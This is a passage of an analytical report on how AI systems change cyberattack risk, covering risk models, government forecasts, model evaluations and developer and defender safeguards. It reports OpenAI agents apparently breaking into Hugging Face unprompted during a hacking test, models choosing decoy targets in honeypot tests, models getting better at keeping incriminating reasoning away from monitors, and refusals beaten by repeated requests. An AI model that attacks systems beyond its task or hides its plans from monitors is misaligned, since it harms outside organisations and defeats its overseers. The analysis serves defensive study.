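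When a novice uses an agent, the novice's skill hardly affects the outcome. This is close to the case in the bottleneck model where AI raises everyone to at least a certain level. But the challenges had no active defenders, and RAND had chosen the goals, so the study shows this only for finding and carrying out the steps.

RAND concludes it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. "Script kiddies", people who attack with programs written by others, used to need someone more skilled to write those programs, but Claude Code can write them on request. In April 2026, the remaining barrier was installing Claude Code, and a chatbot can help with that.

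One of the agents also found traces of an earlier model's attack on the same system and used them to save time and money, so the cost of that run is a poor guide to the cost of attacking an untouched system. The run also suggests that organisations that only partly clean up after a break-in could be cheaper to attack again.

Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that most current AI systems can carry out attacks automatically, but that all of them still do better in the hands of a skilled attacker. RAND's second study can't measure this advantage because no expert directed the same agents for comparison. The challenges were also too easy to reveal it, since an expert can't improve on an agent that already solves everything unaided.

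### How risk models use benchmark scores

The bottleneck model's numbers are invented, but researchers have tried to estimate real ones. They have to use an AI system's test score to estimate a change in the number or success of attacks, which also depends on people, money and targets.

#### Attack costs at Google DeepMind

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is a "cost collapse" at attack stages that used to require a lot of money, time or expertise, such as finding a previously unknown weakness. These requirements have largely limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

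Their method resembles the way statisticians measure inflation. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, which serve as the "basket" of goods whose price they track. They used records of past break-ins and experts' estimates to identify the stages attackers find hardest. They then test an AI system on those stages, measuring how long it takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. They use the results to calculate a score for how far the system could lower the cost of a whole attack.

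A hypothetical example shows why it makes sense to focus on bottlenecks. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to find a weakness and $5,000 to write deceptive messages. AI that cuts the cost of the messages by 90% saves $4,500. The same percentage cut to the cost of finding the weakness saves $54,000, which brings the cost of the attack down to $46,000. A state that could already afford the attack saves money, but a criminal group with $50,000 to spend can now afford it for the first time. The biggest change in behaviour may therefore come from attackers whose budgets were just below the old price, and a calculation of success rates can easily miss this.

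Rodriguez and colleagues also separate "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. In early 2025 they thought AI mainly offered speed and scale. But the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of their 50 challenges, so that conclusion is now mostly outdated. The distinction is still useful because throughput uplift mainly benefits people who could already carry out such attacks, while capability uplift benefits those who couldn't.

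#### A network of probabilities

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and estimate the damage itself. They built models of nine kinds of attack, ranging from fairly ordinary crime to state operations. Each combines four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

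The bottleneck model covers only the chance of success, and the number of campaigns per operator covers part of the second factor. In Murray and colleagues' version, the chance of success depends on a series of steps from MITRE's ATT&CK, each with its own probability.

The researchers first estimate each factor for attackers who use little or no AI, drawing on past cases and intelligence reports. Experts then estimate how the factor would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, another hacking benchmark. They give a best guess and a range. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, links the factors. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range and combines the values, which produces a spread of possible totals.

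Because the four factors multiply, small changes compound. If AI raised each factor by 20%, expected damage would slightly more than double. Errors compound too, so if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. None of the four factors consistently explained most of the increase, and neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently gained more from AI. This fits the bottleneck model, where how the three attackers rank depends on which skills AI supplies and how one measures the gain.

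The evidence for this finding is weak, however. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine cases, revising their answers after discussing their disagreements. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts mostly agreed with the real ones on probabilities, but they often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers or attempts. They may therefore have underestimated the effect of novices, if novices matter mainly because there could be so many of them.

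The choice of benchmarks can also make planning harder to account for. An AI system can score high on Cybench and still be poor at chaining, as Mythos Preview's results showed. A risk model that uses only Cybench can't reflect progress at chaining once AI systems reach the maximum score. The experts can allow for planning in their estimates, but then the most disputed part of the calculation depends on their judgement rather than a test.

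Murray and colleagues find that AI helps attackers most with three of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, including "Execution". In ATT&CK, "Execution" means running the attacker's program on a victim's machine, so the result isn't evidence that AI is better at execution than at planning.

### What the NCSC expects of states, criminals and novices

The NCSC has access to classified intelligence as well as public research, and it makes separate judgements about different attackers. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, it expected only highly capable states to benefit fully from AI in advanced operations in the near term, because they had the money, expertise and good training data. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and said that skilled people would have to stay involved.

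The NCSC thought skilled criminals would concentrate on getting around the safeguards of existing AI systems and then sell the results as a service. Their customers would include novices, hackers for hire and "hacktivists" (people who hack for a political cause). The NCSC expected AI to improve these customers' abilities "from a low base", mostly for opportunistic spying and disruption.

Unlike the bottleneck model, this account includes trade between attackers. A novice doesn't need to get past a safeguard or set up an agent if a criminal group has already done so and sells access. The group does the difficult part once, and the number of people who can attack then depends more on price and trust than on skill. A safeguard that stops most novices directly may therefore still fail to keep the capability from them.

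By late 2026 the NCSC was looking ahead to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports three judgements that bear on particular attackers:

- China, Russia and other states will "highly likely" use AI routinely in cyber operations to pursue their geopolitical goals.
- China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, and highly likely intends to.
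- Attackers will highly likely use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

States get the most attention in these judgements, partly because of their motives. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive links about three-quarters of attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states. That share doesn't show how much states will gain from AI, because it reflects motive as well as ability. A thief may prefer a victim that pays quickly and attracts less police attention.

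The NCSC also thinks attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale by 2028. This kind of attack needs little strategic planning and suits almost anyone who can run an agent. Most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 already relied on familiar methods. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with flaws in public-facing software, deceptive messages, misused accounts or flaws in remote-access services. An attacker with AI therefore doesn't need to invent a new method to get in, although getting in is only the first stage of a campaign.

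The expectation that skilled people would have to stay involved looks weaker after Zero Energy, though it could still be right for real, defended networks. But in December 2026, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described progress in leading AI models as changing the risk for "all organisations", a broader concern than what a few capable states could do.

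### Kimi K3 and the spread of capability

Who gains also depends on who can get a capable model without effective safeguards. A state may be able to build or steal one. Most other attackers have to get past a developer's safeguards or use an open-weight model. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long attackers who can't get past safeguards must wait for the same capabilities.

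In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared before Moonshot published the model's parameters. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since published them under its own licence.

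| Test | GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full control achieved on ExploitBench, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported Mythos Preview's first complete attacks. It averaged close to the same number of steps as Claude Opus 4.6 (16), which was released about five months earlier. Ten attempts allow only a rough comparison, but the result suggests a shorter delay on long attacks than GLM-5.2's, which was nearly seven months.

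The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never managed to run arbitrary code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* emphasises this gap.

Kimi K3 could therefore get through a weakly defended network while remaining poor at the most demanding kind of execution. That may be enough for a novice or an ordinary criminal, because many networks contain weaknesses that others have already learned to exploit. A state team with its own ways of breaking in could use the model for the laborious work of moving through a network afterwards. A model with this profile is least useful to a criminal group that wants to attack well-maintained systems but can't develop its own attacks on them.

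Kimi K3's low success rate matters less when no defenders are watching, because ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Price also matters. According to AISI, a full-length attempt on the range at the developers' advertised prices would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.6. But cheap attempts help only if some succeed, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did poorly on the range.

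Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused shorter tasks, but AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. A refusal that takes a novice three follow-up messages to overcome, as in RAND's trial, may therefore barely slow an automated system.

In mid-2026, AISI measured a delay of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI treats this delay as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model matching its results on Zero Energy would appear between about March and June 2027. This is a simple extrapolation, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026. Kimi K3 failed to gain full control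 on ExploitBench, which is a reason to expect a longer delay for the hardest skills.

### When there is no human attacker

An AI system might also attack without a person directing it. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI models had tried on their own to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. One failed attempt is weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, but the target was a real organisation that actively defended itself.

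Planning matters most when an AI system acts alone, because no person can make up for a weakness in it. In the bottleneck model, a system with an execution score of 0.8 and a planning score of 0.1 succeeds 64% of the time when the state team supplies the planning, but only 8% of the time alone. If its planning score improves to 0.7, the state team's success rate doesn't change, but the system's own rate rises to 56%. Someone who judged the danger only by how much the AI helped skilled humans would miss this increase.

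How much strategic planning the system needs depends on why it attacks. An agent with an ordinary task might break into another computer because it finds something there that would help. The task already supplies the purpose, and perhaps the target, so operational planning could be enough. A campaign of its own would require far more, because the system would have to choose an aim, keep itself running, pay for computing power, avoid notice by both its developer and its victims, and adjust its plans over weeks. Human attackers normally do all of this for the AI they use.

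A model that started an attack by itself could use its full abilities as soon as its developer connected it to the right tools, possibly before anybody outside the company knew the model existed. Novices, by contrast, may have to wait months for an open-weight version of a leading model, and criminals may have to find a way past its safeguards.

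## What AI developers can do under each profile

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, monitor accounts and limit who can use its strongest versions, but it can do none of this once someone runs its open-weight model privately. When the developer hosts the model, the evidence it gets of an attack depends partly on whether the person or the model plans it.

If a person does the planning and uses the model only for execution, each request might concern a single script or error message, much like the requests that security staff make every day. Checking one request would usually reveal little, so the developer would have to look for patterns across the whole account. If the model does the planning, the attacker has to give it a goal, which can give the developer more to detect, although the attacker may not have to tell it much.

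### What one request reveals

A developer can express its suspicion of an account as odds and update them with each piece of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is how many times as common a piece of evidence is among attackers as among honest users. Suppose that attackers hold 1% of the accounts that ask for a certain kind of help. If honest users make the same request just as often, L is 1 and the probability that an account belongs to an attacker stays at 1%, however sophisticated the software that checks requests. If the account also shows three signs that are each five times as common among attackers, the probability rises to about 56%. These numbers are invented, and real signs would overlap, so together they would be less informative. Even in this favourable case, if a developer banned every account with all three signs, about 44% of the banned accounts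 would belong to honest users.

The 2025 espionage campaign fits this account fairly well. The attackers gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless, and Anthropic noticed them because their activity was sustained. More broadly, Guru and colleagues found that the riskiest banned accounts often looked ordinary except in how they linked techniques together. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long autonomous operations and the points at which a model decides where to go next.

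OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards at several levels. The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, programs that sort activity into acceptable and suspicious, monitor the larger models' internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Other software scans certain conversations, and another system looks for unsafe patterns that appear only across multiple conversations.

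OpenAI reasons that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so a safeguard that misses one step may still catch another. The risk of being caught compounds over the steps, as a model's errors do in a long attack. If each of ten steps had an independent 20% chance of triggering a safeguard, only 11% of attacks would get through. But the chances aren't independent when a person does the planning, because whatever makes one request look ordinary probably makes the others look ordinary too. The person can also do some steps without the model.

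### How much a planning model has to know

A model that finds a route through a network needs an objective, such as control of a particular server, and an attacker and an authorised tester would give it the same one. The difference between a test and a crime is often permission, and the developer can't tell from the objective whether the user has it. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* counts dual-use work, which both attackers and defenders do, as abuse if the user has malicious intent or lacks permission.

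Only a model doing strategic planning would need to know who would gain from the attack and how. In the espionage campaign, Claude did a good deal of operational planning while the attackers hid their purpose from it. An attacker can therefore use a model for operational planning without revealing much.

When a model can plan and run a whole intrusion, the developer can still require proof of identity and permission for that use without bothering everyone else, because far fewer people have a legitimate reason to run a whole intrusion than to ask about a script. The model's reasoning and commands also leave a record of its plan, whereas a human planner may keep the plan off the developer's servers.

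### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, to decide which safeguards a model needs. The framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, and a model can reach either in two ways.

| Level | Through finding and exploiting weaknesses | Through whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses that matter in real operations | Automates complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |
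| Critical | Without human help, finds unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and builds working attacks on them | Devises and carries out a new kind of complete attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |

The whole-attack condition for Critical is partly a planning test. The model is given only a high-level goal, so it has to work out the steps itself, and it can't just repeat a known attack because the strategy must be new. The target also has to be better protected than the High threshold requires.

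GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two levels. OpenAI reports that the model finished the cyber range The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, but the range is a weakly defended network with a planted route. In July 2026 OpenAI rated the model High, explaining that the model could find weaknesses and pieces of attacks but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

The next model was harder to classify. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which mostly gives evidence about finding and exploiting weaknesses:

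- GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious weaknesses in the same part of Chrome that had become public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown weaknesses along the way.
- In assessments led by experts, it combined unknown weaknesses in a hardened browser into an attack that ran commands on the computer behind it. It also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system.

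Combining several weaknesses takes planning, but none of these results required the model to find its way through a network. Outsiders therefore couldn't learn much from the Critical rating about whether GPT-6 Astra could run a campaign. Zero Energy provided evidence on that question three months later. According to Thesis9, AISI thinks the result supports the whole-attack condition in particular.

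By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it Critical as well, in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). The rating seems well founded, but it covers less than "Critical" might suggest, because neither of its conditions requires a model to stay hidden or choose its own victim. Anthropic's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum records it, does mention intrusions that are hard to detect.

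Since either condition is enough for a Critical rating, the rating also doesn't show a model's capability profile. A model that builds excellent attacks on single programs needs limits on that work, while one that plans well needs closer monitoring of long operations. Meta's thresholds are more informative about the profile because "Cyber 1" concerns the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, and "Cyber 2" concerns finding and exploiting critical unknown weaknesses.

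### Safeguards after the Critical rating

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the public version to defensive work such as secure code review and blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

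Refusing 91.5% of requests would achieve little if an attacker could try for ever. The earlier formula for an intruder on a defended network applies here too, with closing an account in place of removing the intruder. If the developer closes one account for every five refusals, an attacker whose requests get through 8.5% of the time has about a 32% chance of success. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, the chance would be 78%. Refusals and account checks therefore reinforce each other. But an attacker who could open three accounts would raise the 32% to about 68%, which is a reason to verify identities. (The formula is as crude here as before, and one success seldom amounts to a whole attack.)

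OpenAI varies its safeguards by account. If OpenAI considers a user higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests, and the monitoring system takes more context into account. This is a sensible response to attackers who do their own planning, provided that OpenAI can identify them before they have what they need.

Progress on refusals isn't guaranteed. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects and adjusted what the models refuse. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

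#### Vetted access through Daybreak

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, gives OpenAI some of the information that a request alone lacks. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant could strengthen security more widely.

In August 2026 the programme gained two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate software that screens requests, for work such as investigating incidents. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, for advanced vulnerability research and authorised practice attacks.

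OpenAI notes that even with Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some requests that could serve attackers as well as defenders, such as practice attacks on systems in everyday use. That is why the company trained GPT-5.6-Cyber separately.

A more permissive model isn't necessarily more capable, though. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding weaknesses and writing reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns. A defender might therefore want to use both models, and an attacker who gained vetted access would get a more permissive assistant but not necessarily a more skilled one.

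The obvious risk of such a programme is a stolen or misused account. OpenAI still monitors the approved users of GPT-6.2's more permissive version, but an approved tester's ordinary work can look much like an attack. The developer may have to check whether the work stays within the tester's permission, which is hard to do from the outside. A model trained to respect those limits might help. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the newer specialist model the company launched in November was trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. But if a tester lies about the scope, the model could stay within it and still attack an organisation that hasn't given permission.

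### Anthropic's ARiES score

Anthropic has published more about how it compares attackers. Its AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) gives an account between 0 and 100 points, based on activity in Anthropic's chatbot, its coding agent Claude Code and its service for software developers. Anthropic combines the output of its safety classifiers with outside and internal intelligence about threats. Guru and colleagues describe three components:

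- The threat profile concerns the person behind the account, including evidence of malicious intent.
- The model's contribution is how much Claude added to the harm that the person was trying to do.
- The impact is the damage that followed or could follow.

Anthropic adds the components:

ARiES = threat profile + model's contribution + impact

Traditional risk equations multiply their factors, as did the bottleneck model of planning and execution. Multiplication makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks one ingredient fails. The purpose of ARiES is instead to decide which cases deserve attention. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally gets a coding agent to produce a working attack that could spread by itself. The user has no malicious intent, so multiplying the factors would give zero, but Anthropic would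 certainly want to know about it. The same applies to someone who has built malicious software but hasn't yet used it on a known victim.

The scores support looking at what an account does over time. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), and the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the whole score (r = 0.27). Each explains less than a tenth of the variation. Moving between machines was the strongest sign of high risk. The few accounts that used Claude for this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 across all accounts.

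This last result may be partly circular because Anthropic also uses ARiES to rate the techniques themselves and had good reasons to rate work inside a victim's network highly. A larger problem is that the study covers only banned accounts, so it shows that ARiES can rank known attackers, but not how often it would give a high score to an honest penetration tester, who also moves between machines.

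Anthropic handles each request to its most capable models according to how clearly harmful the request is. It automatically blocks requests for prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale. It directs riskier dual-use work to its Cyber Verification Program, which lets vetted defenders continue. Through Project Glasswing, it studies the hacking abilities of its strongest model before releasing it widely. Blocking individual requests should work best when their purpose is obvious, while verification is more useful for requests whose purpose is unclear.

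### What a threshold based on CTF scores would miss

Since late 2025, a fixed CTF score would have been a poor guide to when to add safeguards, although using one would spare developers many difficult judgements. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that CTF scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A 75% threshold would have triggered safeguards that November, about three months before OpenAI first treated a model as High and while Irregular was still finding that models lost their way in real networks.

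After that, the threshold would have provided no further information. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored near the maximum on Irregular's short tasks, but Astra's success rate on whole-attack scenarios was more than double Sol's, and OpenAI's rating rose from High to Critical. A score on short tasks can therefore overstate the danger while models plan badly, then fail to reflect the increase in danger as their planning improves.

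The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers give their models different tools for these tests, which makes scores hard to compare between companies. It recommends using evidence from several evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, though it acknowledges that nobody knows exactly which combination would be enough. It also describes testing models before developers add safeguards, after they add them, and as close to release as possible.

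Its most useful recommendation is to test bottlenecks directly. Developers would check whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five kinds of work:

1. planning an attack;
2. discovering unknown weaknesses;
3. developing complex malicious software;
4. gaining further access within a system;
5. carrying out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself.

The Forum's examples of attack planning are gathering public information about threats and collecting information on targets. These are mostly reconnaissance, so testing them might not show whether a model can find a route through a network. Operational planning is tested mainly in exercises that cover the whole attack, where a failure could equally be due to poor execution. A developer that wanted to measure planning would need another test, ideally one that gives the model reliable tools and lets it choose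 the route.

The Forum also notes that most companies' thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-funded groups. This omission is significant if models execute better than they plan, because skilled groups can supply the missing plan. Thresholds based on help for novices would fit better once models can also plan well.

### When no user asks for an attack

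Refusals and vetting are little use when the model itself starts the attack. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra therefore address misuse by people separately from unauthorised action by the model. Unauthorised action is a risk during development as well as after release.

In the July incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten security. It then created "honeypot" tests, which surround the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy systems that a model might attack instead of solving its task. In tests that imitated the original exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

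This is encouraging, but a model might also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI warned in a later revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can automatically stop activity that seems unauthorised. Monitoring the reasoning should be especially useful against a model that plans, since the plan may appear there before the model acts on it. But this evidence is becoming less reliable, because GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning contains and less likely to include anything incriminating. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at avoiding detection in some tests.

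These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, so they don't show that the models do so in normal use. But they suggest that developers shouldn't rely on reading a model's plan in advance, and should restrict which systems it can reach.

### The cost to legitimate defenders

Safeguards that can't distinguish attackers from defenders will obstruct some defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it accepts that they cause friction for harmless users. Monitoring for unauthorised actions also sometimes interrupts long tasks, including those with no obvious connection to security.

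Delays can be dangerous if a defender needs to understand an attack already under way. OpenAI also argued in July that wide access had safety benefits, because GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing weaknesses than at exploiting them in real attacks. It expected this advantage for defenders to shrink as models improved at attacking, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that it has.

One reply is that most defensive work doesn't need the strongest model. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex retry a blocked request on a less capable model, which should be adequate for many routine tasks. Another reply is that developers can vet users and make exceptions only for those who can justify them. Daybreak Red, for example, reduces refusals for users OpenAI approves.

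Smaller defenders may find it harder to get approval. A large security company can easily show that it would strengthen security for others, while the only technician at a small hospital may struggle to. OpenAI's rules for Trusted Access for Cyber also prevent approved organisations from extending that access to their own customers, so a small organisation can't get it through a supplier. The restriction is reasonable, since OpenAI has vetted only the supplier, but it leaves out some of the organisations that most need help.

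The hardest objection to answer is that refusals may burden honest users more than attackers, who can switch to open-weight models. This objection is persuasive for work those models already do well, but less so for a leading model's newest abilities, where a delay of several months gives defenders time to prepare. Refusals can also slow novices, as RAND's trial suggests, even when they don't stop them. A developer could therefore reduce the burden on defenders by concentrating its strictest refusals on abilities that open-weight models lack, and relaxing them as those models catch up. It would have to keep comparing its models with the alternatives, much as the Forum's bottleneck tests already require.

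## What defenders of networks can do under each profile

Most organisations can control their own networks, but not which models attackers use or what safeguards those models have. The best way to spend their limited time and money depends partly on how well attackers' models plan.

If models carry out steps cheaply but plan badly, attackers will try many known weaknesses on many organisations and get in wherever one remains unfixed. Defenders then gain most from patching software quickly, taking systems off the internet, strengthening logins and watching for conspicuous activity.

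If models also plan well, they can combine small faults into a route that nobody knew existed. Some attackers will get in however careful the organisation is, so it becomes more important to separate systems, limit what each account can access, and practise responding and recovering.

### Attempts, routes and hours

A simple model shows why patching speed matters against attackers who make many attempts. Suppose that attackers try a newly exposed weakness at random, r times a day on average, and that the organisation takes t days to fix it. Then:

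chance that an attacker gets in first = 1 − e^(−rt)

With one attempt every ten days, an organisation that patches after two weeks has a 75% chance of a break-in, compared with 5% if it patches within 12 hours. If cheap AI makes attempts ten times as frequent, a break-in within two weeks is almost certain, and even the 12-hour patch leaves a 39% chance. To get back to 5%, the organisation would have to patch in little more than an hour. (All these rates are invented.)

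Fast patching does less against an attacker who searches patiently for mistakes. Suppose a network has ten possible routes to its most valuable data, each with a 10% chance of being open by accident. An attacker who tries two routes and gives up has a 19% chance of success, while one who tries all ten has a 65% chance. Closing five routes for good still leaves the patient attacker with a 41% chance. The network's defenders therefore need to detect the search while it is under way, or limit the loss when it succeeds.

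A search takes time, but an organisation that reads its alerts only in office hours could still lose to a slow and noisy attacker. If GPT-6.2 Astra began an attack when staff left at 5:30 in the evening and took its median time on Zero Energy, 15.4 hours, it would finish just before nine the next morning. GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours would fit inside a weekend.

### The Five Eyes statement and the NCSC's December advice

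In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned company boards and executives that AI would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NCSC's *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They told leaders to get the basics right, give security staff authority and resources, and expect products that are secure by default.

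The agencies seem mostly to have had in mind AI that makes attacks easier to carry out. They wrote that AI lowers barriers for attackers, makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it. Of these effects, only the added complexity might require a model that plans well. But the agencies also wanted leaders to be confident that their controls would work in a real incident, and warned against relying on a single solution. In separate guidance, New Zealand's NCSC recommends ways to detect and contain malicious activity across the whole network, which an organisation needs once an attacker is inside.

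The British NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on 1 December. KBY Technologies sets out its three priorities for technical teams:

1. Reduce what the internet can reach, and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". Many systems can move behind a company login or private network. For those that remain, the organisation should know that they exist, maintain them fast enough, detect suspicious activity, and be able to isolate and recover them.
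2. Replace or remove old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an attacker may already control them.
3. Strengthen everything else, with passkeys (logins that use a cryptographic key instead of a password) or a second login check, tested backups, practised incident response and no unsupported software.

The NCSC was reacting to evidence of good planning, but its first two priorities mainly help against attackers who plan badly. That is reasonable for most organisations, because one with an unpatched server on the internet has little reason to worry yet about a model that can invent a new attack route. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet government-backed standards such as Cyber Essentials, which covers basic protections. According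 to Martin, it had also said in November that best practice would prevent nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

The advice is less helpful to an organisation that has already taken these steps. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices, but the error in its router settings let the models skip most of the outer layer that the NCSC puts first. The NCSC's questions about detection, isolation and recovery are more useful for a network like that, though it gives them less prominence. It expects defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they respond in time.

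The NCSC also cautions that Zero Energy doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It expects open models to reach similar capability during 2027, and says a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. An organisation that accepted a weakness because few attackers could find it should review that decision.

### Whether attackers can use AI more freely than defenders

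Following this advice takes a lot of work, and AI could do some of it. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

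Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attackers get a clear signal of success when an exploit works or a hidden program connects back to them. Automated tools handle such signals well, but defensive work often has no clear sign that it has succeeded. Martin adds that a failed attack may do the attacker no harm, whereas a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

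Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists some of the obstacles the NCSC has in mind, such as getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to install patches and getting approval for a firewall change. A better model doesn't remove any of them. Defenders have also been slow to adopt AI. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, cites research by the company Flashpoint suggesting that only 25% of security teams have actively deployed it.

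The opposing case comes from the same agency. In its annual review, the NCSC says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own or operate the network, can monitor and change it, and can define what counts as acceptable behaviour. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, describes the government's plans to use that advantage:

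- Project DROMOS, a four-week trial that the government extended to live systems, used AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks and found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical.
- The NERV Centre, with £70 million, will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.
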